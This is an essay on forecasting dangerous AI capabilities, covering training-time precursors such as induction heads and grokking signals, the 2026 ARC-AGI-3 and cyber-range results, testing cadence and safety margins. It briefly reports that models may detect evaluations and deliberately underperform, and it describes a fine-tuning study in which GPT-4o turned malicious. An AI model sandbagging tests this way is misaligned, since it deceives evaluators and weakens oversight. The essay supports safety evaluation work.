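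A score of zero is least informative on a long task with all-or-nothing marking, and it becomes less informative as the task gets longer. Suppose a project takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model with a 95% chance of getting each step right will complete the project only 0.6% of the time, and if it tries 20 times, it has an 89% chance of failing every time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 37% of the time. Models that notice and correct their own mistakes will do better, but the improvement that matters may then be in noticing mistakes, which a count of finished projects doesn't measure.

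A score of zero deserves much more weight if the testers also graded the individual steps and found those at chance, gave the model enough attempts to detect a rare success, and fine-tuned it on the task with no effect. Together, these results would be good evidence that a model trained in the same way with twice the compute won't have the ability, but weak evidence about a model trained with ten times the compute or on better data.

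## Abilities that form suddenly during training

Benchmark curves usually compare finished models of different sizes. A developer can also track a single model through training, which consists of many thousands of small adjustments called steps, by regularly saving and testing copies called checkpoints. Some abilities appear within a few hundred steps, after a long stretch in which the model's answers show little or no sign of them. Researchers who looked inside small models during that stretch found that internal changes were already under way. Their experiments let us estimate how far in advance such changes appear, and therefore how long a developer can rely on a check that finds none.

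### From memorising to a rule

Grokking is a network's late and sudden move from memorising its training examples to solving new ones. The usual demonstration is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, 90 plus 10 is 3. Researchers train a small network on some of the possible sums and keep the rest for testing. Within a few hundred steps, the network gets all the training sums right but does little better than guessing on the others. Thousands of steps later, with no change to the data or the settings, its test score climbs steeply. Xu (2026) points out in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* that the usual scores provide no warning of this. A network with a perfect training score and a poor test score may be about to grok, or may never grok.

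*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2023 study in which Nanda and colleagues worked out how a grokked network adds. The network combines numbers using trigonometric identities, much as one adds angles on a dial. The researchers then measured how much of this mechanism each saved checkpoint contained. It had grown gradually throughout the plateau, while the network still relied on memorised answers. The test score jumped once the mechanism was complete and training had removed the memorised answers.

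So a warning sign was there all along, but only someone who already knew what the finished mechanism looked like could have recognized it. Barez and colleagues also caution that nobody has shown that measurements from grokking carry over to large language models, whose training differs in the amount of data and the number of passes over it.

### Copying a pattern

Induction heads are closer to what real language models do. If a text mentions "Ada Kowalski" and "Ada" comes up again later, a model with an induction head will give "Kowalski" a high probability, even if that name never appeared in its training data. This takes two attention heads in successive layers. The first, a previous-token head, adds to each token some information about the token before it, so "Kowalski" now includes information about "Ada". The second, the induction head, uses this information to find a token that came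 right after an earlier "Ada", and copies it. A standard model with only one layer can't do this because the second head needs the first one's output.

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues studied how these heads form. They examined 34 models, and all those with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, according to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025). They measured how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, using nats, a unit of prediction error. The difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. A gain of 0.4 nats means giving the right token about 1.5 times as much probability. When they built the previous-token step into the architecture, one-layer models gained the ability too, and deeper models gained it earlier. This is good evidence that the two-part mechanism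 causes the ability.

The training loss had only a small bump at that point, because it averages over every kind of text. Barez and colleagues note that most such transitions are too small to cause even a bump. A smooth loss curve is therefore very little evidence that no new ability has formed. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports a similar mismatch in a model with only 3.6 million parameters. The model's output changed from fragments to real words at a point that was visible in word statistics but not in the loss curve.

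### A forecast for each run

Researchers gathered most of this evidence in hindsight, by taking apart a finished mechanism and tracing it backwards. Gunner Levi Howe's *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (July 2026) tested whether the previous-token head could be used to forecast when copying would appear in a particular run.

Howe trained 45 small models on an invented language. Thirty had two layers and differed only in their random seed. The other 15 could not develop the copying ability. Ten saw the same language without repeated passages, so copying would not have helped, and five had only one layer. Researchers need runs like these 15 to count false alarms, but ordinary training experiments rarely include them.

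The model counted as having the ability once seeing an earlier copy of a random sequence improved its predictions by 2 nats in two consecutive tests. An improvement of 2 nats means the model gave the right token about seven times as much probability. The alarm fired when an attention head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10 for attending to the previous token.

The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came before the ability in all 30 runs, by a median of 975 steps (range 825 to 1,125), or about 15% of the run. Runs with earlier alarms also gained the ability earlier (rank correlation 0.977). None of the 15 blocked runs set off the alarm.

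A simpler rule, which fired when the training loss fell below a threshold that Howe chose as the best in hindsight, had the same rank correlation of 0.977. But its median lead was 50 steps, and at worst it fired 25 steps after the jump, so it was detecting the jump as it happened. Howe had planned to judge the rules by correlation alone, and reported afterwards that this was a mistake. The models' behaviour was no better as a guide. Copying improved slightly before the jump, but the timing of that improvement had almost no relation to when the jump came (a correlation of −0.03).

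Howe then finalized the rule, published it, and trained new models to test it. The rule predicted that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. This was right in all 10 runs of a wider model that saw fewer repetitions, and in 9 of 10 runs on a different invented language.

Later runs showed that the interval between alarm and ability varied with the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, lengthened the interval by a factor of 2.27, and halving the batch size, the amount of text processed in each step, lengthened it by a factor of 2.35. The alarm's position as a proportion of the time from the start of training to the ability was more stable, with a median of 84% across 80 runs with various settings and a range of 74% to 90%. Howe noticed this only after the fact, but then tested it on five new runs with an untried learning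 rate, and all five fell within the range. Nobody knows why the proportion takes this value.

### How long a null lasts

This ratio allows us to work out what the *absence* of an alarm is worth. If the alarm fires at step a, the event comes no earlier than 1.11a. If there has been no alarm by step t, then a must be greater than t, so

event step > 1.11 × t

A developer who sees no alarm at step 5,000 can expect no copying before step 5,550. None of the 80 runs was an exception, though by the rule of three the true exception rate could be as high as about 4%. Seeing no alarm therefore cuts the odds that copying will appear in the next 500 steps, rather than much later or never, by a factor of at least 25, which is stronger evidence than most observations in this field provide.

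The table shows that the same null result quickly becomes weaker evidence as the period gets longer. Except in the first row, the table assumes that the event comes at exactly 1.19 times the alarm step and is equally likely at any step in the period.

| If the event is coming within | Chance of no alarm by step 5,000 | Null divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 500 steps | under 4% | over 25 |
| 1,250 steps | 24% | 4.2 |
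| 2,500 steps | 62% | 1.6 |
| 5,000 steps | 81% | 1.2 |

Finding no warning signs is very good evidence that the ability won't form while the run gets 10% longer, but almost no evidence about whether it will form before the run doubles in length.

For continuous coverage, a developer has to test again before each null result expires, so each test can come at most 11% later in training steps than the one before. Getting from step 1,000 to step 100,000 takes about 45 tests. Testing only when the number of steps has doubled would take seven, but it would detect the warning sign in time for only about a quarter of events, assuming events are spread evenly across the doublings.

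The notice is also proportional to how long training has already run, so abilities that form early give very little. In a 90-day training run, an ability that formed on the last day would give two weeks' notice, while one that formed at the end of the first day would give less than four hours. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that induction heads, which help models learn from examples, appear in the Pythia models at around step 1,000 of 143,000. A developer who first looked 5% of the way through would find the ability already there. Some mechanisms leave more time. A second kind of head with this role appeared at around step 16,000 and then strengthened gradually.

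Public models show the same order of events, but their checkpoints are too far apart to measure how long the previous-token head appears before copying does. In OLMo-2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, Howe found the previous-token head but no copying after 1 billion tokens of training. The next checkpoint in the comparison, at 21 billion tokens, could already copy.

### A false alarm by design

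In the first invented language, a previous-token head was useful only for copying, so the alarm was unusually free of false positives. Howe therefore designed another language in which knowing the previous token also helped a model predict the next one directly. In this language, the head formed whether or not copying was possible, and the alarm went off in all 10 runs in which copying was blocked, between steps 650 and 4,400.

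The remedy was to require two signs in the same test, the head and a slight improvement in copying. The improvement alone had also given some false alarms, but the two signs together gave none in the 10 blocked runs. In the 10 runs that could learn to copy, the combined alarm predicted the order perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

A warning sign that gives false alarms can still be informative when it is absent. If the head forms in every run, seeing it doesn't change the odds that copying will follow. But copying requires the head, so a run without it is not about to start copying. The developer will get this reassurance less often, because the head had formed by step 4,400 even in all the blocked runs.

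The absence of a warning sign stops being evidence against an ability when a model can acquire the ability by another route. An early version of Howe's language placed repeated passages at predictable distances, so a model could have copied by position without any induction head. A preliminary test caught the problem. Olsson and colleagues used an altered architecture that supplied the previous-token information directly, which let one-layer models copy without a separate head for it. Someone watching for that head would have seen nothing. A developer who changes a model's design may therefore remove the warning sign without removing the ability.

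Tuning a monitor to avoid false alarms can make its warnings less reliable when the training procedure changes. Howe analysed 466 grokking runs, and one forecaster that combined several signals gave a median of 10,400 steps' notice, with no false alarms on runs that had learned the wrong structure. It gave far less notice on runs with a different training procedure, because the features it had used to avoid false alarms no longer indicated the same thing. Another probe seemed to give 34,200 steps' notice but failed when Howe tested it on new runs, because it had mostly been detecting the changes that Howe had made to the training.

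### Other signals inside a network

A forecaster can also predict the timing of induction heads without looking inside the model at all. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted an equation that uses only the number of sequences per step, B, and the number of tokens per sequence, C:

steps until induction heads form ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

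With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the equation gives about 2,800 steps. Predicted and observed times, measured in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. The equation gives the same answer for every run with the same settings, so it can't explain why some of Howe's models took 1,750 steps longer than others. But it does help interpret the absence of an induction head. With those settings, finding none at step 500 is not evidence about whether one will form, because the equation doesn't predict one until about step 2,800, while finding none at step 6,000 would suggest that something is blocking it.

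Xu studied grokking by measuring how much the order of two batches of training data affects the resulting model. If swapping them makes a big difference, training could take the model in quite different directions. The tasks were translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. The measure rose sharply before grokking in 26 of the 27 runs that grokked, with no detectable rise in the other.

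A rise in the measure is a poor guide to when grokking will happen, because grokking came anywhere from 1.2 to 44 times as many steps into training as the rise did. But the absence of a rise is nearly as useful as it is with Howe's measure. In all but one of 27 runs, if there was no rise by step t, there was no grokking before step 1.2t. Laplace's rule therefore puts the chance of a miss at about 7%, so seeing no rise would divide the odds of imminent grokking by around 14. The absence of a sign can be informative even when the delay between sign and event varies, as long as the sign reliably comes first. False alarms are a bigger worry. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, runs that never grokked also showed a rise of 30 to 50 times, well above the tenfold rise the alarm requires, though the alarm also requires a minimum absolute level.

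A sign that appears long before an ability may not help predict it. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, tracked how many independent dimensions a model's internal activity uses for a given task. The number collapsed early in training and then recovered. On hard tasks this always happened before the model gained the ability, and for a logic task in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters the gap was about 49,000 steps. But the number reached its lowest point at step 32, both in that model and in the 410-million-parameter model, which never scored above 28% on the task and later fell to 4%. A sign that appears at the start of every run can't show which runs will gain an ability, and developers will never observe its absence.

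Billa's result for easy tasks is more informative. The models learned these tasks during the collapse itself, which left no time for a warning sign to appear first. Whether a sign came first depended on how hard the task was for the model, and a given task generally gets easier as models get bigger. If this pattern holds more widely, the chance that a near ability leaves a sign (s in the extended fossil formula) could be lower in stronger models.

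Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether forecasts within a training run are possible. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* examined public Pythia checkpoints and found that abilities and new attention patterns appeared in the same interval between two checkpoints. When the team copied the patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, the earlier model could do the task. This shows that the patterns were the bottleneck, but not that they formed before the ability did. The blog post *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* concludes that nobody can predict exactly when an ability will appear in a single run.

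The checkpoints were mostly 1,000 steps apart, so a lead of 975 steps could easily fit between two of them. That would reconcile the two results for abilities that form in the first few thousand steps, but not for later ones. If an ability forms at step 50,000 and Howe's proportion applies, the precursor should appear nearly 8,000 steps earlier and be visible in several checkpoints. Unless someone finds a lead that long, it is safer to treat the proportion as a fact about copying in small models than as a general law.

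### Closer to the frontier

The nearest thing to a test on a large commercial model concerns harmful behaviour rather than an ability. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. With enough insecure code or false health advice, the model gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. An internal feature that the team had linked to toxic characters in fiction and other text became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% on a 44-prompt test for misbehaviour. The test first detected misbehaviour when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad.

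A developer who relied on the 44 prompts would have found nothing at 5%, although the internal measure already showed a change. This is encouraging for internal monitoring, but the experiment compared separately fine-tuned models, so it didn't measure how early a warning would come within a single training run. Wang and colleagues had also identified the feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned, and they acknowledge that finding an unknown problem would be harder. GPT-4o is also now well behind the strongest models.

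No published work has shown that an internal precursor can forecast a new ability during the training of a frontier model. Barez and colleagues found that nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective, and that nobody has published a system that monitors a large training run and intervenes when a sign appears.

Howe acknowledges that the forecasts concern one ability, named in advance, whose precursor other researchers had already found, in models small enough to train on a single consumer graphics card. Howe also notes that a frontier developer usually has one run of its largest model and no blocked runs to compare it with. The developer could make some at a smaller scale by removing the data that an ability depends on, but would then have to assume that the sign behaves the same way in the full-sized model. It would also need to remeasure the ratio after any change that affects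 learning speed.

The lack of known precursors is harder to fix. For most of the abilities people worry about, such as carrying out a long cyberattack unaided, researchers haven't identified an internal part of the model that has to form first. Until they do, a developer who reports that nothing unusual happened inside the model during training hasn't shown that warning signs of those abilities were absent, because the developer had nothing specific to look for.

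## Two tests of 2026 that AI models failed and then passed

Because researchers don't know which internal changes come before most dangerous abilities, developers and governments mainly test finished models. A failed test is evidence about one model under one set of conditions, but people often use it to judge how soon models will gain an ability. In 2026, AI models failed two tests and then passed them within months. One is a set of puzzle games that people find easy, and the other is a simulated company network that a model has to break into.

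### Puzzle games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares how many actions a model and people need, so a model that solves a game inefficiently gets less credit. When the foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%.

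The foundation now tests models in two ways. In the standard setup, every model gets the same simple interface and can carry forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| Model | Date of score | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | spring 2026 | 0.4% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1 June | 1.5% | |
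| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize reported the Opus figure in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* and the GPT-6 Astra figures in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's November results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, but its predecessor had come within a tenth of a point of that score two months earlier.

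On the standard setup, the score rose by 55 percentage points between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which ARC Prize called "a noticeable step-function change". But percentage points can understate progress near zero. If we divide each score by its distance from 100%, as when converting a probability to odds, the result grew about 21-fold from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and about 20-fold from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, so the second step was no bigger than the first on that scale.

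In hindsight, it is easy to choose a scale that makes a result look predictable. In July, someone with only the first two OpenAI scores could have forecast 15% for the next model by assuming the same gain in points, or 64% by assuming that the odds would grow by the same factor. The rise to 7.8% was a good reason to expect a higher score soon, but not a basis for choosing between those forecasts.

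### What two settings concealed

Part of the jump came from elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget that testers use to bring out what a model can do. OpenAI's staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly, since it had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) traces much of the trouble to the test software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. The model therefore had to work out each game again at every move.

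OpenAI's team turned on the two settings that fix this, which its products already used. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The team estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. Someone who saw only the first score would have put the model at 28% of the human average, when it could already reach 80%.

GPT-6 Astra's scores varied even more, from 17.5% to 99.9%, depending on the setup and how much reasoning the testers allowed. With reasoning switched off, it scored 96.7% on the adapted setup, so keeping track of the game mattered more than thinking for longer. Strands Agents, a project that makes software for running AI agents, reported a similar gap for Anthropic's Opus 5, which scored 30.16% officially and 99.95% with the project's own tools.

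ARC Prize reasonably defends the standard setup because it compares all models on the same terms and a truly general AI should be able to cope with it. But anyone who wants to know whether an ability is near needs the higher score, because users will look for the setup that works best. The foundation now publishes both scores.

Weak elicitation makes a negative result weaker evidence that an ability is not close to emerging. Suppose a well-run test has an 80% chance of detecting an ability that is close, and false alarms are rare. A negative result then divides the odds that the ability is close by 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5. If poor settings cut the chance of detection to 30%, a negative result divides the odds by only about 1.4.

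A model may also underperform on purpose, a problem that better settings wouldn't solve. In the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and may then understate what they can do.

The scores under 1% in March were good evidence that the models of the time couldn't play these games under those conditions, but poor evidence of how models would do in September. A late July result was a much better guide, because a model with its memory intact was already close to the average tester. The ability improved quickly, but the official score made the change look more sudden than it was.

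### Breaking into a simulated company

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. A model has to carry out a whole attack on its own and recover from its mistakes. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which represents the network of a small, weakly defended company. The institute had deliberately left a route through it.

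Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest range, has stronger security controls and no planted route. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the details for both Astra models.

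| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had a dozen attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. At the same confidence level, GPT-6 Astra's true rate is at least 76%, so luck can't plausibly explain the difference.

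Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test conditions. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards and gave them no internet access. The network was smaller than most company networks and had automated defences, but no security staff were watching it. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, so although they had no login details, they effectively started like an intruder who already had a foothold.

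Because of the error, the result doesn't show whether the models could have got in from outside. The error probably doesn't explain why one model failed and the others succeeded, assuming all three had the same head start. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. It also acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger token budget or different prompting, so elicitation may partly explain its earlier failure too.

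### What came before the break-in

The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for much longer. It published the results for all three models on the same day, so outsiders learned of the failure and the successes together. The negative result they could have relied on was OpenAI's report, in the documentation for GPT-5.6, that its models had been unable to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets without help.

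The same document also reported that the models could find weaknesses and build parts of an attack, which was a warning sign. There were further warnings in other tests. In *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the news site Yellow reported that an early version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and a later version in six. GPT-5.5 also completed it in three of ten attempts. Human experts would need about 20 hours to complete the range, according to The Decoder.

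*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on shorter tasks. On simulated network attacks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%. On finding and exploiting software weaknesses, they averaged 100% and 85%. The older model therefore had most of the skills a long attack needs. Since a long attack can fail at any step, a modest improvement in reliability can greatly increase how often the whole attack succeeds.

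That probably accounts for only part of the jump. The institute also saw both Astra models do original security research, forming and testing their own ideas, which it had never seen before in its ranges. If GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't do this at all, a new ability contributed to the jump along with better reliability. The success rate on the range rose abruptly, while most of the shorter skills had improved gradually. The evidence doesn't show whether the research ability developed abruptly or gradually.

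Irregular also reported that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, although the same model solved Zero Energy every time. The two organisations used different targets and probably different budgets, and the institute's setup error made its test easier. Even so, someone who read only Irregular's assessment would have seen a null result for an ability that another tester found in the same model.

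An observer in July should have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was unlikely to carry out such an attack reliably, but a successor might well. OpenAI soon had stronger evidence. In early August, within about six weeks of releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it announced that it could not rule out that its coming Astra model would reach "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk.

### How often to test

Someone who ran ARC-AGI-3 only in March and September would have seen scores under 1% and then, on the adapted setup, 99.9%. If they had also run it in June and July, they would have seen the rise begin.

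Suppose a warning sign is visible for L months before an ability is complete, and a laboratory tests every D months. If the two timings are unrelated, the last test before completion is equally likely to fall anywhere in the preceding D months, so the chance that it falls while the sign is visible is L/D, or 1 if L is longer than D. Multiplying by d, the detection probability for a test that takes place while the sign is visible, gives

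chance of a warning = d × min(1, L/D)

If warning signs last three months and tests come every six months, half of all new abilities will appear without a test in the warning period. If progress then doubles in speed, the signs last a month and a half, and the chance that a test falls in that period drops from 50% to 25%. If a test in that period detects the sign 80% of the time, the chance of a warning drops from 40% to 20%. A null result then lowers the odds that the ability will arrive within six months by a factor of only 1.25, instead of 1.7. Both factors assume that every such ability leaves a sign.

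A warning is useful only if it leaves time to respond. If a developer needs R months to analyse the result and put safeguards in place, the warning sign has to appear in a test at least R months before the ability is complete, so L − R replaces L in the formula. The table assumes an 80% detection probability and a response time of one month.

| Signs last | Tests every | Chance of any warning | Chance of a warning in time |
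|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 40% | 27% |
| 1.5 months | 6 months | 20% | 7% |
| 1.5 months | 3 months | 40% | 13% |
| 1.5 months | 1.5 months | 80% | 27% |
| 1.5 months | 2 weeks | over 80% | about 80% |

When progress doubles in speed, the chance of a useful warning falls to a quarter of what it was, because the response still takes a month. Testing twice as often only partly makes up for this, and the laboratory has to test four times as often to restore the original 27%. It could also prepare safeguards in advance, which shortens the response time R and may be cheaper than running more tests.

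### Windows that get shorter

A doubling in speed is a realistic assumption. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Staff at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

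According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central estimate is that a combined index of benchmark scores has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

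Suppose the warning signs of an ability used to last three months, and still appear at the same distance below the full ability. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, they now last about 1.6 months. A test run every six months would then fall within the warning period 26% of the time (18% to 33% across the confidence interval), down from 50% at the old pace. Even if progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the chance would be 36%. A testing schedule that was adequate in 2025 could therefore have become inadequate by late 2026.

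METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and according to Lorica it found no obvious bottleneck to progress speeding up further over the next year. The warning period could keep shrinking. However, most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the estimate.

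Cyber tests show a similar change. The AI Security Institute measures how long the tasks that models can complete reliably would take a human expert. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the newer trend.

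It would therefore be safer to schedule tests according to progress. A developer could test whenever a general capability index has risen by a set amount or training compute has grown by a set factor, with a maximum number of weeks between tests. An index can miss an unusual jump in one skill, but testing would become more frequent when progress sped up.

### Setting the alarm early

Another remedy is a safety margin, which means acting at a level of ability well below the dangerous one. If ability doubles every T months, the margin has to cover the time until the next test plus the response time:

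margin in doublings = (D + R) / T

Suppose the danger begins when a model can reliably complete attacks that would take an expert 40 hours. The laboratory tests its models every six months and needs one month to respond. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every eight months, the alarm should be set at tasks of about 22 hours. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the alarm should be set at 14 hours, and if progress then doubles in speed again, at about 5 hours.

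The margin must also allow for better elicitation after release. If new tools could triple the length of the tasks a model completes, as two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's puzzle score, the 14-hour alarm would also have to drop to about 5 hours. Gains on puzzles may not carry over to task length, but setting no margin would mean assuming that nobody will find a better setup than the testers did.

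Companies use early-warning thresholds, but recent experience at Anthropic shows that a threshold provides little protection if its margin is too small. In August 2026, the company publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR had access to a private version of the report and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In that version, Anthropic considered its central estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

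An estimate of 1.97 can't show that the true value is below 2. If the uncertainty were proportionally as wide as in METR's index, the upper end of the range would fall below 2 only when the estimate was below about 1.4. A company that wanted to be confident of acting in time would need to set its warning threshold there. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but judged that the models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold.

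METR (2026) had also found that the previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few participants and badly framed questions.

### The commitments in force

Anthropic's two risk reports came out six months apart. If such reports were the only check, an ability that followed its warning sign by a month and a half would usually arrive before the next report. But the large developers also test individual models before release, and the more important gap is the period when staff already use a model that outsiders haven't seen.

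OpenAI has since tied some checks to stages of development. It required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as intended, before staff could use it. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extended this to all models, requiring a review before any model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Such checks automatically keep pace with development, but they don't cover abilities that form partway through training unless the developer also tests unfinished versions.

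Companies can change these policies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The team argues that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. It found that companies often used phrases such as "may consider" to leave decisions for later, and that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear explanation.

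Several companies have revised their policies since then, so the scores are out of date, but governments now rely on these policies. California requires large developers to publish a safety policy and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice that requires a policy meeting certain criteria. A law like California's requires a company to follow its own policy, but a company that promised to test only every six months can comply and still miss the warning.

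### Failing the easy test

Full tests are expensive, so developers often start with easier ones. If a model fails the easier test, they infer that it can't pass the full one. This inference is sound only if models that can pass the full test nearly always pass the easier one.

Suppose half the models without the dangerous ability fail the easy test. If only 2% of those with the ability would fail it, a failure divides the odds that a model has the ability by 25. If 30% would fail it, because the test is badly set up or measures something else, a failure divides the odds by only 1.7. The cyber ranges fit the first case fairly well, since models completed the weakly defended network months before any model solved Zero Energy. ARC-AGI-3 shows how the second case can arise. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on games that ordinary people can solve, but had already settled a problem that mathematicians had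 failed to solve for decades. For a failure to be strong evidence against the ability, the easy test has to be easy for AI models and draw on the same skills as the harder test.

Once a model starts passing the easy tests, its developer can no longer rule out the dangerous ability, though a pass doesn't prove that the model has it. OpenAI was in this position with Astra in August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the company delayed the model's release after its safety tests. OpenAI made that decision months before the Zero Energy results appeared.

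### Acting on incomplete evidence

A complete demonstration is possible only once the ability exists, but acting before then will sometimes restrict a model that would have been harmless. Those restrictions hinder legitimate work. Axios also reported that security staff who defend networks were getting frequent refusals from AI models, and that OpenAI had introduced a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted defenders.

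When to restrict a model depends on how bad each mistake would be. If failing to restrict a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as restricting a harmless one, a developer should restrict the model once the probability of danger exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. Suppose the developer starts at 20%, and a six-monthly test with a 40% chance of catching a sign finds nothing. The probability falls to about 13%, which is still well above 5%, so the decision doesn't change. A test with a 90% chance of catching a sign would lower the probability to about 2%, and the developer could reasonably go ahead without restrictions.

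Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research accounts for this problem by applying when the company either observes or expects a sufficient speed-up. In its amended securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. An expectation is easier to dispute than a measurement, and a company under commercial pressure could just as easily expect too little. But a rule that accepted only observations would take effect after the speed-up had begun.

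Governments can also treat a closed model's first success on a test like Zero Energy as a warning sign that the ability may soon be available without any safeguards. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. The AI Security Institute cautions that past gaps don't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps. If they do so within three months of the publication of the Zero Energy results, network operators have only until about the end of February 2027 to prepare.

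## Ecosystem collapses with and without warning

Researchers haven't been testing AI models for long enough to know how often a new capability comes with a warning. Ecologists have decades of measurements from lakes, seas and animal populations, some of which changed suddenly. They also have a theory of what a warning should look like, so they can count how often one comes before a sudden change and how often one appears when no change follows. We can use these counts to estimate how strongly the absence of a warning counts against a sudden change.

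### Slow recovery

A shallow lake can be clear, with plants covering the bottom, or murky with algae. Each state tends to sustain itself, because plants hold the sediment in place while algae block the light that plants need. If the flow of nutrients into a clear lake keeps rising, the lake may look much the same for years and then suddenly turn murky. It has passed a tipping point, where the clear state stops being stable. Cutting nutrients to their level just before the change may not make the lake clear again.

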